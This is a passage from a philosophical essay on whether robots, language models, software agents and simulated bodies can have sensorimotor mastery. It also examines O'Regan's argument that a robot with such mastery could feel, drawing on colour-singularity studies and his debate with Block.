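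Egbert and Barandiaran ran ten trials with each kind of sensor and chose one robot of each kind to study closely because it showed a wide variety of habits. Some other robots settled early into one pattern and stayed there. They plotted which nodes each chosen robot visited over time and picked out the repeated patterns by eye. The light-sensing robot had seven, which included both following and avoiding the light, and it returned to one early habit after about 1,000 units of time without it. Habits also depended on the kind of sensor. Both robots developed a way of circling the source, but through quite different sequences of sensor and motor values. In a further comparison, with 50 trials of each kind, motor activity was more alike among robots with the same kind of sensor than between the two kinds. The sensorimotor contingencies had shaped the habits although no part of the controller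 described those contingencies.

Egbert and Barandiaran conclude that these habits have problems of their own. A self-driving car that takes someone to dinner is solving the passenger's problem, whereas a habit vanishes unless the robot keeps performing it. The programmers chose the rate of decay and could have removed the danger by setting it to zero, but that doesn't settle whether the problem is the habit's own, because a cell doesn't choose how fast its membrane breaks down either. A more serious difficulty is that the robot does nothing to rescue a habit nearing extinction, because a node has the same influence on the motors whether its weight is 5,000 or 1. The habits are precarious, but they resemble the robust cell, which carries on as before while its sugar runs out, and so fall short of sense-making by Froese and Ziemke's definitions. It is also hard to say who has the problem,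 since the robot is no worse off when one habit dies out and another takes over. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that the whole network of habits could form a kind of self with an interest in its own survival, but they leave that to future work.

Woolford and Egbert built a controller that does respond when a pattern is failing. They tested it on a task that Randall Beer devised in the 1990s for artificially evolved agents. A robot slides left and right along the floor of an arena, with seven sensors pointing upwards, while circles and diamonds fall towards it one at a time. It has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The controller has five units, each responsible for one stage of behaviour, such as the stage between seeing an object and either touching it or losing sight of it. Each unit repeats movements from similar occasions in the past. The controller keeps those movements available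 if the next stage then ends in one of its usual ways, and inhibits them otherwise.

The robot gets no reward for catching circles, but the arena is set up so that a circle returns sooner if it is caught. A caught circle reappears 100 units up, and a missed one 300 units up. For diamonds, the reverse holds. Objects fall at 12 to 16 units a second, so one that starts 200 units higher takes 12.5 to 16.7 seconds longer to arrive. The controller gives a stage 8 seconds to reach a usual ending before it searches for another way to continue. After missing a circle, the robot therefore waits too long with nothing in view, and the controller inhibits the movements that led to the miss.

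Over 64 runs, the robots caught 37 per cent of the first 20 circles and 97 per cent of the last 20. They avoided 76 per cent of the first 20 diamonds and 99 per cent of the last 20. A typical robot learned to move to a certain position relative to the object, sweep its sensors across it, and then either stay or get out of the way. When Woolford and Egbert swapped the effects of the two shapes, robots with the same controller learned to catch diamonds instead.

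The mark that inhibits a movement works much like a reward with only two values, except that it tracks whether the robot's own sequence of activity continued as usual. But Woolford and Egbert designed that sequence, set the conditions for passing from one stage to the next, and arranged the arena so that keeping the sequence going would solve the task. They acknowledge this, but reply that the controller would still favour whatever kept its activity stable without such arrangements. Perhaps it would, but the five units also stay in place however badly the robot does. The robot can lose its stored movements, but never the structure that sets the norm. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has precarious habits but does nothing to preserve them, while Woolford and Egbert's robot repairs its behaviour to suit a structure that isn't precarious. Neither combines precariousness and adaptivity in the way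 Froese and Ziemke require.

### Sheepdogs and conscripts

A robot that combined them would matter here only if the second step of the objection were true, and a standard of success required someone to whom success mattered. People and animals often become skilled at things for somebody else's purposes. A shepherd trains a dog to drive sheep into a pen, though the dog has no use for penned sheep. An army teaches a conscript to shoot at targets he would never have chosen. Nobody doubts that the dog's skill at herding and the conscript's skill at shooting are real.

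An enactivist can reply that the dog and the conscript both have goals of their own. The dog enjoys the chase or wants praise, the conscript wants to stay out of trouble and get home, and other people's goals matter to them because of these. This preserves a difference between the conscript and the missile, but it changes the requirement. The objection was about where the standard for a performance comes from, and the standard for the conscript's shooting comes from the army. Barandiaran and Egbert's complaint about artificially evolved robots, that one process establishes the norm and another follows it, therefore applies to the army and the conscript too.

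His mastery also doesn't depend on what he cares about. Suppose he comes to hate the war and decides to miss. To shoot a hand's breadth above the target every time without his sergeant noticing, he needs the same control of sights, trigger and breathing as he would to hit it. His goal is now the opposite of the army's, but his skill is unchanged. If he stops caring altogether, he may shoot carelessly, but he won't have forgotten how to shoot well. Caring might still be necessary for feeling anything, though O'Regan denies this, but that requirement would be separate from mastery.

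Some of the standards that apply to perception don't appear to depend on goals. If the modelling tracker predicts that a step to the right will reveal a light switch, and there is no switch, the prediction is wrong whether or not anyone wants the light on. Froese and Ziemke would say that the tracker's numbers are about a switch only from an observer's point of view. That is a real objection, but it belongs to Hutto's dispute about representation, which giving the tracker a metabolism wouldn't obviously settle.

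Froese and Ziemke also had a practical reason for wanting machines with norms of their own: they expected such machines to be less brittle and better at coping with new situations. Since then, robots with no self-producing organisation have learned to tidy homes they had never seen, so self-production can't be the only source of flexible skill. It may still help, since these robots fail in ways that a dog would not.

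The conscript's real advantage over the missile in mastery is that he can find another way to hit the target when the usual one fails. If his rifle pulls to the left, he will aim to the right after a few shots. This is equilibration, even though someone else gave him the goal. A thermostat can't adjust in this way, so it is fair to say that it has mastery only "by courtesy", but that description fits much less well for a robot that has learned for itself how to tell a circle from a diamond.

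## Language models, software agents and simulated bodies

All the machines considered so far have had something like a sense organ and some way of acting on the world, even if these were only a thermometer and a boiler. A language model is a program that continues text. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers counts senses and embodiment among the features that standard language models supposedly lack and that consciousness might require. But these models receive input and produce output, and engineers now connect them to programs that let their output change what they receive next. Whether this amounts to sensing and moving depends on what a body contributes to sensorimotor contingencies.

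Pak describes that contribution geometrically. At any moment a sense organ covers some region of space, which he calls its sensory volume. For an eye this is roughly a cone in front of it, and for an electric fish it is a cylinder of electric field around the body. When the animal moves, the region moves with it. Pak calls the space containing this region "ambient space", a term he chose to cover simulated agents as well as physical ones.

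This suggests a test that applies whatever the agent is made of. A law has bodily structure if the action moves the region from which the agent gets its input, and there are other things to find around that region. Moving back should then restore the old input unless something has changed, and the same movement should have the same kind of effect regardless of what is there.

### A model that only writes text

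A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the program adds it to the text so far and feeds the whole text back in. If xₜ is the current text and aₜ is the token the model produces, then:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ followed by aₜ

The model's output therefore changes its input according to a fixed rule, but the change never adds information from outside the text. When a camera slides 0.1 metres sideways, its new picture helps show how far away the cup is, whereas a model that writes "elliptical" gets back the same text with "elliptical" at the end. Writing out the steps of a sum may help the model reach the answer, as pencil and paper help a person, but all the figures come from the sum itself.

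A user's replies do come from outside the model. If the model generates a question about which city she lives in, her reply may be "Leeds", which the model couldn't have worked out. Its input therefore depends on its action, but the exchange is more like writing letters than looking round a room. The question affects the input through another person's decision to answer, and the model can't take the question back to return to its earlier input.

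It is also hard to say where the model ends and its surroundings begin. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) raises this problem from an enactivist point of view. The system might be the text being processed, the fixed series of operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. To speak of a movement and its sensory effect, we have to distinguish the agent from what it senses, but in a language model the same text serves as memory, input and the record of what the model has done.

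The way these models learn is a further reason for doubt. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the main stage of training with the words "Elephants don't play". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "chess", and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The next word in the text is "chess" whatever the model predicts, so at this stage the model's output has no effect on its input. It learns to predict text but gets no practice at discovering the effects of its own actions. Later stages, however, do reward or penalise text that the model itself produced.

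Pak cites an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein that shows what this kind of training might leave out. As one kitten walked around, its movements carried a second kitten along in a basket. Both saw much the same changes, but only the first kitten caused them by walking. The second kitten later failed to respond properly to a visible drop. The result shows that exposure to the right sequence of input isn't always enough, though it concerns how kittens develop and doesn't prove that every system must learn by moving.

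### Describing a law and exercising it

A language model can easily state how a coin's outline changes when the coin tilts. If a coin 24 millimetres across is tilted 60 degrees from face-on and seen from far enough away, its outline is 24 millimetres long and 12 wide, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. The model can also give the figures for other angles and explain why they hold, which most people who see coins perfectly well couldn't do.

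Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, lectured on optics. He could describe how light behaves in an eye, including what would happen if the eye moved, but he did not use this knowledge in his own perception. He did, however, have mastery of touch. A language model is in Saunderson's position with respect to sight, and it has no equivalent of his sense of touch. It can describe contingencies that hold for a body with eyes, but its own input never changes in accordance with them.

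A multimodal model, which takes pictures as well as text, comes a little closer to mastery. Someone can show it a photograph of a table and ask what would be visible from the opposite side. A correct answer is evidence of counterfactual knowledge, and correct answers for many unfamiliar tables would be evidence that the model hadn't just memorised typical scenes. But the model cannot move round the table to check its prediction. Somebody else controls the camera, so even a perfect score would leave open whether the model could find a hidden cup by choosing where to look. If the examiner lets it request the next photograph ("one metre to the left, facing the table"), its answers start to affect its input, and it can use the relation between movement and view that it has been describing.

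Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson use a traffic light to make a similar distinction in a 2024 reply to two defenders of language models. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) applies the example to programs that generate video. Such a program may predict green, yellow and red in the right order without understanding how someone could change the sequence. If the light breaks down, or somebody needs to stop the traffic, the program has no other knowledge to draw on. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that an enactive system, which can intervene and explore when its expectations fail, differs from the video generator in kind and not just in accuracy.

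The example is a stronger objection to video generators than to language models. A language model asked about a broken traffic light will probably suggest treating the junction as a stop, pressing the pedestrian button or calling the council, because people have written about all of these. It has learned from descriptions of interventions as well as regularities. But if it can only send text, it can't press the button and see whether the light changes.

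### An agent that scrolls, opens and clicks

A software agent is a language model inside a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. Suppose that one is reading a file of 2,000 lines through a window that shows 40 at a time. Its actions are scrolling up and down, and its input is whatever the window shows. With lines 101 to 140 in view, it scrolls down by ten:

- Lines 111 to 140 are still there, ten rows higher up.
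- Lines 101 to 110 have gone, and lines 141 to 150 have appeared at the bottom.
- Scrolling up by ten restores the original view.

This law passes the test because the window covers a region of the file, the command moves that region, and the rest of the file is there to find. Every line shifts by the same amount whatever is written on it, so the law depends on the apparatus, as the law for a turning camera does. Other laws depend on the file. An agent that starts at the top and scrolls a full window at a time reaches the end after 49 scrolls, so it can find the file's length by scrolling, much as a person can find a wall's length by running a hand along it. A page of text has no depth, so there is no counterpart to the law for a sliding camera, by which near things shift more than far ones.

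Other commands fit less well. Opening a file by name replaces the entire view at once, with no intermediate views. Many agents can also load a whole file into their input with one command, which leaves them nothing to explore within it. Moving a cursor across a screen is more like moving a hand, since a menu may open as the cursor passes over it. Some commands also change the thing being explored. After the agent deletes a file, for example, the next listing doesn't include it. Bodily exploration can change its object too, as when a hand squeezes a sponge, so these commands can still fit.

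The fact that engineers invented these laws is no reason to dismiss them. Pak describes an experiment in which a ribbon joins a baby's limb to a mobile overhead. Kicking doesn't normally move things in the air, but the baby discovers that it now does and develops her own way of playing with the mobile. The ribbon is as artificial as a scroll command, but the baby already has a limb that she can feel and move without the ribbon. A software agent's commands may change from one day to the next, with no more permanent body underneath. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that tools define the "bodies", interfaces and environments of such agents, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

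Agents also often start with a written description of each tool, whereas the baby had to find out what the ribbon did. An agent may read that a command called "scroll" takes a number of lines, and then use it correctly the first time. Unlike Ryle's chess pupil, who knew the maxims but couldn't apply them, the agent can easily put a description into practice, at least for simple tools. So although describing a skill differs from exercising it, language models aren't permanently limited to describing.

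In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) propose that a system would show sensorimotor mastery by anticipating how its actions change its input, registering surprise when the input doesn't change as expected, and telling things apart by practical knowledge of how they behave. A software agent can do at least some of this. If it scrolls and sees the same lines, it may conclude that the command failed and try another. A button and a picture of a button can look identical in a screenshot, but the agent can click to find out which it is.

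The ARC-AGI-3 test measures a related ability. It puts a program into small games without instructions, so the program has to discover what its commands do and what counts as winning. When Barandiaran and Almendros revised their paper in 2025, they cited ARC-AGI-3 among the tests that were then easy for people and hard for language models.

A high score would be evidence that a software agent can learn and use unfamiliar laws linking its actions to its input, though the games needn't involve a moving point of view. The score would be evidence about the language model together with the program that carries out its commands and returns the results, so any mastery might belong to the whole system.

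Chandaria and colleagues write that a language model "has no sensorimotor coupling at all", which is a fair description of a model that only writes text. They also require senses and actions to be linked continuously. A software agent has a coupling, but it acts in turns. If a log file grows while the agent is composing its next command, the agent won't detect the change until it reads the file again, and it can't correct a scroll halfway through. Eyes also take in the world one glance at a time, so acting in turns can't rule out all perception, but it does rule out skills such as keeping a sensor aimed at a lamp by adjusting the arm as it swings.

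### What enactivists deny to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models by three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others set out in 2009, not by how well the models perform. They use a bacterium swimming towards sugar as their model of an agent.

The bacterium produces and maintains itself, a condition they call individuality. A language model does neither, and after training, its activity has no lasting effect on it except through the text it reads back. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions.

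The bacterium's own organisation also determines what is good or bad for it, which satisfies the condition Barandiaran and Almendros call normativity. A language model gets its standard from the error that the training program calculates. They concede that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked, but they take its failure to notice them unasked as a sign that it has no standard of its own. This evidence is getting weaker, because models trained to reason step by step sometimes reject an earlier step and start again without being asked. Their argument about where the standard comes from doesn't depend on this evidence, but it concerns autonomy, and the example of the conscript showed that real skill is compatible with a standard that comes from someone else.

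The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, bears more directly on perception, since it matters most for exploring one's surroundings. It requires an agent to be the source of its interactions with the world. A patient isn't acting when a nurse turns her over, for example. This is the one condition that Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet. They regard a language model as basically reactive, since a prompt starts it and it runs from there to its next output, but they allow that a model which feeds on its own output and has tools can partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. An agent that decides for itself to open a second file because the first one refers to it is doing more than reacting to the original request.

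They conclude that a chatbot is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They accept that its training text, interfaces and hardware can be called kinds of embodiment, but not sensorimotor embodiment in their sense.

Rafiee and Sutton approach the subject from reinforcement learning, a field Sutton helped to found, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They think this method shares some structure with the enactive view because the learner gathers its own data. But they find it lacking, since someone else chooses the reward and researchers tend to treat the body as an implementation detail. They argue that sensorimotor contingencies depend on which movements a body can make and where its sensors are, so they cannot be specified as abstract mappings without a body. Yet their closing list of open questions includes whether embodiment in AI means a robot body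 or could mean "a software agent with tools and APIs" (the interfaces through which programs send each other commands). The scrolling window makes it hard to answer with a flat no, because what the agent can reach, and in what order, depends on the size of its window and the commands it has.

### The embodiment indicator

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 properties, drawn mostly from neuroscientific theories, that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. One of these "indicators" is embodiment. According to the definition reprinted in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), a system has this indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including at least some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control.

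This definition does not require a physical body. Butlin, Long and colleagues adopted as a working assumption computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On that assumption, a body can matter to consciousness only by affecting what a system computes.

The indicator requires a system both to have counterfactual knowledge and to use it, so the modelling tracker has the indicator but the bare tracker doesn't. A text-only language model doesn't qualify by explaining how a coin looks when tilted, because the contingencies have to link the model's own output to its own input. A software agent that scrolls because it expects to find the end of a function below the window probably does have the indicator, if choosing commands counts as control. But on that generous reading, a chatbot that words a question carefully to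 get a useful reply might have it too, and embodiment would then require very little.

Butlin, Long and colleagues applied their indicators for agency and embodiment to three systems: PaLM-E, a language model that plans for a physical robot; a system that controls the body of a simulated rodent; and DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which carries out tasks in a three-dimensional virtual world. They thought the Adaptive Agent was the most likely of the three to count as embodied, although only PaLM-E was connected to a physical robot. Their definition requires a system to model the effects of its movements, so having a robot arm is not enough.

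Others have been quicker to claim that a system has the indicator. *Position Paper* (2024) proposes "Agent AI", a kind of system that predicts the best action from instructions, sensory input and its past actions. The paper states that the system fulfils the principle of embodiment because it learns from the relationship between its actions and their outcomes. This doesn't follow, because a tracker can learn from its errors which value of k works best without ever predicting what a turn will do. To establish that Agent AI has the indicator, its designers would have to show that it uses a model of its actions' effects.

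Even a system that clearly met the embodiment indicator would not settle whether such systems are conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* imagines a machine with every indicator on the list and argues that we should still suspend judgement about whether it is conscious. A successor to the list, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), treats indicators as grounds for being more or less confident that a system is conscious. The embodiment indicator is more directly useful for assessing mastery, because mastery may partly consist in modelling the effects of one's actions and using that model.

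### Bodies in a virtual world

A simulated body has all the structure that the scrolling window lacks. A controller sends commands to the joints of a virtual figure. The simulator calculates the figure's new posture, draws the view from a camera in its head, and sends the picture back. If the head moves sideways, a virtual cup shifts more in the picture than a tree behind it, because the simulator uses the same geometry as a lens. Moving the head back restores the view. Some of the laws relating movement to changes in the picture come from the apparatus, and others come from the objects.

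Rafiee and Sutton cite work in robotics showing that a change in a robot's physical form can change what it can perceive. Moving the virtual camera from a simulated figure's head to its knee also changes the sensorimotor contingencies, so their dependence on a body doesn't by itself rule out simulated bodies.

Chandaria and colleagues doubt that a simulation is enough. They want a system to be subject to delay, noise and resistance from its environment, and they suggest that in a simulation these are "programmed parameters" that mimic constraint without the same direct causal force. They are partly right, since a virtual wall has no mass. But the wall does stop the simulated figure, through real events in a computer that determine what input the controller receives next. A simulated storm can't make anyone wet because that requires water, whereas a sensorimotor contingency requires only that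 input depend lawfully on action, as the controller's input does.

Suppose that a controller has been steering a real robot around a kitchen, and engineers replace the robot with a simulator that returns the same signals the robot's sensors would have sent. The controller issues the same commands and makes the same corrections. It is just as well attuned, makes the same predictions, and can recover from the same mistakes. If it had mastery of sensorimotor contingencies in the real kitchen, it is hard to see what part of that mastery it has lost. Requiring mastery to involve real cups and tables would add a condition about what the contingencies lead to, beyond command of the contingencies themselves.

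People in virtual reality provide some support for this. Leisman, Roy and Alfasi (2026), in *Perception as self-organizing interaction*, list virtual environments among the ways experimenters alter sensorimotor contingencies, and report that perceptual experience reliably changes as a result. For these people, visual laws calculated by a program can evidently replace optical ones. But they bring their own necks, muscles and balance organs with them, and they learned to see outside the headset, so their case doesn't show that a controller could do without physical bodies altogether.

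An autopoietic enactivist will object that the simulated figure has nothing at stake. Neither does the robot in the kitchen, so the objection gives no reason to rank the robot above the simulation.

In practice, no simulator is as accurate as the one in the example. Rafiee and Sutton complain that heavy reliance on simulation keeps learning away from the full variability of real movement. A programmer may give a virtual sponge a single stiffness value, so that it yields the same way at the edge and in the middle, wet or dry, and never tears. A controller could fully master squeezing that sponge and still be unprepared for a real one.

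## O'Regan's argument that a robot with mastery would feel

If a robot mastered the squeezing of sponges, whether as attunement, prediction or skill, O'Regan would not conclude that it felt their softness. He thinks that mastery settles what a feeling is like, and that something more cognitive makes an agent conscious of it. Pieced together from his writings of 2010 to 2014, his argument runs:

1. Sensorimotor laws constitute the quality of a feel. Feeling softness consists in engaging with something that yields when one presses it.
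2. Bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness constitute the presence of a feel, which is what separates feeling a sponge from thinking about one.
3. An agent consciously feels a quality when it has a self, and this self has higher-order cognitive access to the fact that it is exercising its mastery.
4. Engineers could build all of this.
5. So a robot could feel.

The argument depends on the claim that sensorimotor laws constitute feeling. If the laws only influence how things feel to creatures that already have feelings, a robot could obey all of them and feel nothing.

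### Evidence from skin and colour

O'Regan's evidence for the first premise includes sensory substitution. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a device that turned a television camera's picture into a pattern of vibration on a grid of 400 points pressed against a blind person's back. O'Regan claims that vibration on the skin can feel like vision as long as it changes with the user's movements in the way that visual input does. Gerard Guarniero, a blind man who trained with such a device, wrote in 1974 that once he had learned to scan with the camera, the sensations no longer seemed to be on his back.

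Guarniero's skin was the same as before, so his report is good evidence that the laws affect what stimulation feels like. But the report is about where things seemed to be, and it doesn't show that the vibrations took on anything like the brightness of a lamp. O'Regan also cites ferrets that learned to see with their auditory cortex after experimenters redirected the nerves from their eyes. He thinks the cortex changed because the brain had grasped new laws. But the rerouting changed both the input to the cortex and the laws that input obeyed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

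Colour is a harder test, because seeing red doesn't seem to involve doing anything. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for a law in the way surfaces change light. The eye has three kinds of cone, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths, so its response to any light can be described by three numbers. Let u be these numbers for the light falling on a surface, and v the numbers for the light that comes off it. Philipona and O'Regan calculated that for natural light, v is almost exactly Au, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix that is fixed for each surface.

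To keep the sums easy, suppose that a surface multiplies each cone's number separately. A pale pink card multiplies them by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a strong red one by 0.5, 0.05 and 0.04. Someone carries both cards from a light that gives (100, 100, 100) to a bluer one that gives (80, 100, 140):

- The signal from the pink card goes from (80, 70, 60) to (64, 70, 84).
- The signal from the red card goes from (50, 5, 4) to (40, 5, 5.6).

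The red card's signal changes almost entirely in its first number. A surface is "singular" if it squeezes the variation in light like this, into roughly a line or a plane. Real surfaces mix the three numbers, so Philipona and O'Regan used the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which A stretches or shrinks a signal along certain directions. They ordered the three eigenvalues from largest to smallest, divided the first by the second and the second by the third, and took the larger result as the surface's singularity index. The pink card's index is about 1.2 and the red card's is 10.

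They then compared the index with the World Color Survey, in which speakers from 110 non-industrialised societies picked the best examples of their colour words from a set of coloured chips. The most singular chips were close to the ones people chose most often, which were good examples of red, yellow, green and blue. In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, Johnson and Wright objected that the index was faulty, that the comparison lacked quantitative analysis, and that it was unclear what the mathematics showed about colour vision. In *Reply to Johnson and Wright*, Philipona and O'Regan answered that their critics had misunderstood both the paper's purpose and some elementary mathematics.

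Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, later found a correlation of 0.64 between how singular a chip was and how often people chose it, across 320 chips. Singularity therefore accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in people's choices. Some of this was due to saturation, or vividness, since the most singular chips also tend to be the most saturated. With saturation held constant, the correlation fell to 0.54, or 29 per cent of the variation. That is still a strong result for a calculation that uses no facts about the brain beyond the sensitivity of the cones.

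Witzel and colleagues found that the particular properties of human cones matter little. When they replaced the cones with artificial sensors of very different kinds, including some that switched on in one band of wavelengths and off elsewhere, most produced much the same pattern. The pattern broke down only when the sensors covered too little of the visible spectrum. This helps the case for robots. O'Regan and Noë's earlier account of colour relied on the unevenness of the human retina, which an ordinary camera lacks, but the law about surfaces holds for nearly any camera that covers the whole spectrum.

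However, the study does not establish that laws constitute the quality of red, because it predicts which colours people treat as special, not how those colours look. If everyone's experiences of red and green were swapped, the correlation would still be 0.64. The matrix A is also the same whether a person carries a card into the shade or a cloud covers the sun, so it describes a sensorimotor law only for someone who moves objects around.

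Witzel and colleagues also designed imaginary surfaces that match the chips under white light but reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. They concluded that these mixtures were the main factor behind the correlation. If so, two cards could look equally red in daylight although only one was singular. Their shared redness then couldn't consist in a law that only one of them obeyed. O'Regan could reply that the brain puts both cards into a category it learned from ordinary red things. The quality would then depend on how the brain classifies a surface, and only indirectly on how the surface behaves.

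The best evidence that action affects perceived colour comes from two 2006 studies by Bompas and O'Regan, which O'Regan cites in *How to Build a Robot that is Conscious and Feels*. In one, people wore glasses with differently tinted left and right halves, so that everything changed colour when they looked from one side to the other. In the other, colours on a screen changed in step with people's eye movements. Afterwards, the same patch looked slightly different in colour depending on which way people had moved their eyes. The experimenters had changed a sensorimotor law, and the quality of an experience changed with it. But medication can also change how colours look, and that doesn't show that redness consists in the drug's chemical effects. The experiments show that sensorimotor laws help to shape the quality of experience, but they leave open whether that quality consists in anything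 more.

### Dreaming of red

People also see colours in dreams, when their eyes are shut and no surface is changing any light. O'Regan and Noë had responded to the problem of dreams by saying that dreams don't require pictures in the head. O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Sins of omission and commission*, complained that this misunderstood the problem, which is that the interaction supposed to account for experience isn't taking place in a dream.

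Block pressed the same objection at much greater length in *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012), an exchange of thirteen short contributions. He repeatedly asked O'Regan to name a sensorimotor law that is common to seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red, and that doesn't also hold for green.

O'Regan's first answer works best for afterimages. Someone who stares at a red patch and then at a white wall sees a green patch that moves with her eyes. If it covers 0.05 radians of her view, it looks 5 centimetres wide on a sheet of paper 1 metre away and 10 centimetres wide on a wall 2 metres away. A real 5-centimetre patch would cover half the angle at twice the distance and look the same size. O'Regan says an afterimage looks like a peculiar surface because it obeys peculiar laws. This is a good explanation of afterimages, which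 come from activity in the cones, but a dream doesn't need any particular input from the eyes, so it has no such laws to obey.

O'Regan says that when someone dreams of red, her brain is in much the same state as when it is tuned to the laws of red, so she has the impression of interacting with something red. Block replies that this is Block's own view, since if a brain state is what all experiences of red have in common, sensorimotor laws are not what makes them experiences of red. O'Regan answers that the state matters only because of the laws it tunes the brain to. But he accepts that a brain in a vat in exactly the same state as the brain of a person seeing red would also experience red, provided the vat gave it a perfect illusion of a physical environment and the brain had fully encoded the person's past.

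This concession changes the first premise, so that the quality of a feel consists in the laws that an agent's brain registers as applying, whether or not they do. O'Regan had moved in this direction by 2010, when an interviewer asked him about patients who seem conscious but can't move. He compared perceiving to the feeling of being at home in one's living room, which a person can have while sitting still because she knows that one way leads to the kitchen and another to the bedroom. He added that such knowledge could even be mistaken, as when a paralysed patient assumes that moving would have its usual effects.

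The revised premise makes it easier for a robot to count as feeling than the original did. If a brain in a vat can experience red, O'Regan has no obvious reason to deny experience to a robot's controller running in a simulation, or even to one that wrongly registers a sponge when its arm is unplugged. It is then hard to see why he and Noë counted the lack of a body against Block's laptop.

Block also asks which laws count. He cites an experiment in which Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy asked people to pick up small blocks while looking elsewhere. People shaped their grip about as accurately for blocks 70 degrees from their line of sight as for blocks 5 degrees from it, although their conscious ability to tell shapes apart was about ten times worse at 70 degrees. Block thinks that only the laws behind the blurry impression can belong to its quality, and that O'Regan could identify those laws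 only by asking what people consciously see, which is what O'Regan is trying to explain. O'Regan replies that every law that affects behaviour counts. In his view, being able to grip the block, or to step over a kerb without looking down, is part of what seeing from the corner of one's eye is like.

That reply avoids circularity, but it implies that the quality of an experience includes abilities people are surprised to discover they have. It also implies that a robot's feel would have a quality for every habit its controller acquired in training, no matter how little the rest of the robot could use that habit.

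### What gives a feel its presence

When a person holds a sponge in a sink, moving her fingers changes what they sense, which O'Regan calls bodiliness. What she senses can also change without her doing anything, as when an insect inside the sponge brushes against her still fingers. He calls this insubordinateness. Grabbiness, which he regards as the most important of the three, is the power of sudden changes to seize attention, as the prick of a pin in the sponge would. Thinking about a sponge has none of these properties to any great degree. The thought doesn't change when she moves her fingers, nothing outside her alters it, and it doesn't seize her attention as a pinprick would.

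O'Regan infers that these properties explain why there is "something it's like" to touch a sponge. They describe fairly well how perceiving differs from thinking, and he also uses them to explain why people seldom mistake a daydream for reality. But a robot vacuum cleaner has all three. The view from its camera shifts when it turns, and also changes if a cat walks in front of it. When it hits a chair leg, its bumper switch interrupts its route. If presence consists in these properties, robot vacuum cleaners already have it.

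O'Regan can agree, because he thinks a quality can have presence without anyone being conscious of it. In his view, a driver who stops at a red light while deep in conversation experiences the red but isn't conscious of it. The vacuum cleaner would lack the kind of awareness the driver has when he notices the light.

Toothache is a harder case for O'Regan. It has as much presence as any experience, but it hardly changes when the sufferer waves her arms or walks around. O'Regan could say that its grabbiness makes up for its lack of bodiliness. But that would mean the properties come in degrees and can compensate for one another, so he would need to say how much of each is enough.

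Explaining how two conscious states differ also doesn't necessarily explain why both are conscious. A person is conscious both when she feels a sponge and when she merely thinks about it, and the three properties may well account for the difference she notices. It doesn't follow that they would produce an experience in something that had none to begin with.

### What the dishwashing robot lacks

The rest of the argument depends on O'Regan's third premise. In 2014 he approached it by asking what people mean when they say that someone is conscious of a sponge's softness. His first answer was that the person is using the fact that the sponge is soft in their current rational behaviour, such as planning, deciding or speaking. He then imagined a dishwashing robot that detects that sponges are soft and plates are hard, and so uses the sponge to wipe the plates. The robot meets this condition, as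 does a person who washes up while absorbed in a television programme, but we wouldn't ordinarily call either of them conscious of the softness.

So the robot must also know that it is using the softness. O'Regan wants evidence that it knows what it is doing in a wider context. A message on its screen saying it was checking for softness wouldn't be enough, because the dishwashing program could print this automatically. While the robot attends to the softness, it should be able to turn instead to the heat of the water, the size of the plates, the noise of the television or the tiredness in its limbs. It should also be able to reflect that there are more dishes than usual, or that it would rather be reading a book. O'Regan's term for using a fact while others like these are available is "higher-order cognitive access".

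Besides showing that the robot is clever, the background helps O'Regan explain how feeling something differs from knowing about it. A person can learn from a book that a sponge is soft, and O'Regan admits that being conscious of this fact is not the same as feeling the softness. He thinks that higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious if one has a suitable thought about it, don't explain this difference. His own explanation is that someone who feels the softness can also access the facts that she is touching the sponge with these fingers and that a pin might prick her at any moment.

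But these are all further facts, and if being conscious of one fact isn't feeling, it is unclear why being able to access twenty should be. Grabbiness gives O'Regan a better answer, because it is more than something the agent knows about. The sponge actually interrupts her thinking and partly controls it. But the vacuum cleaner's bumper switch lets obstacles interrupt and control it in the same way. O'Regan therefore has to maintain that interruption and access together amount to feeling, although neither does alone.

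It would now be easy to build a robot that talked as O'Regan requires. A language model connected to the robot's sensors could remark on the television and complain of tired arms, because people have written a great deal about washing up. O'Regan's own objection to the printed message applies here too. It would be better evidence if the robot used these facts, for instance by turning the television down because it couldn't hear a tap running, or by changing arms when a motor overheated. Such tests are practical, and they measure access, in O'Regan's sense, better than conversation does. He doesn't say how wide the background must be, but he thinks consciousness comes in degrees, so he may not need an exact threshold.

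The remaining requirement is that the robot have a self. In *Heideggerian credentials*, Paine (2014) is broadly sympathetic but thinks O'Regan's account of the self wrongly leaves out emotion.

### Frogs, babies and organismic feel

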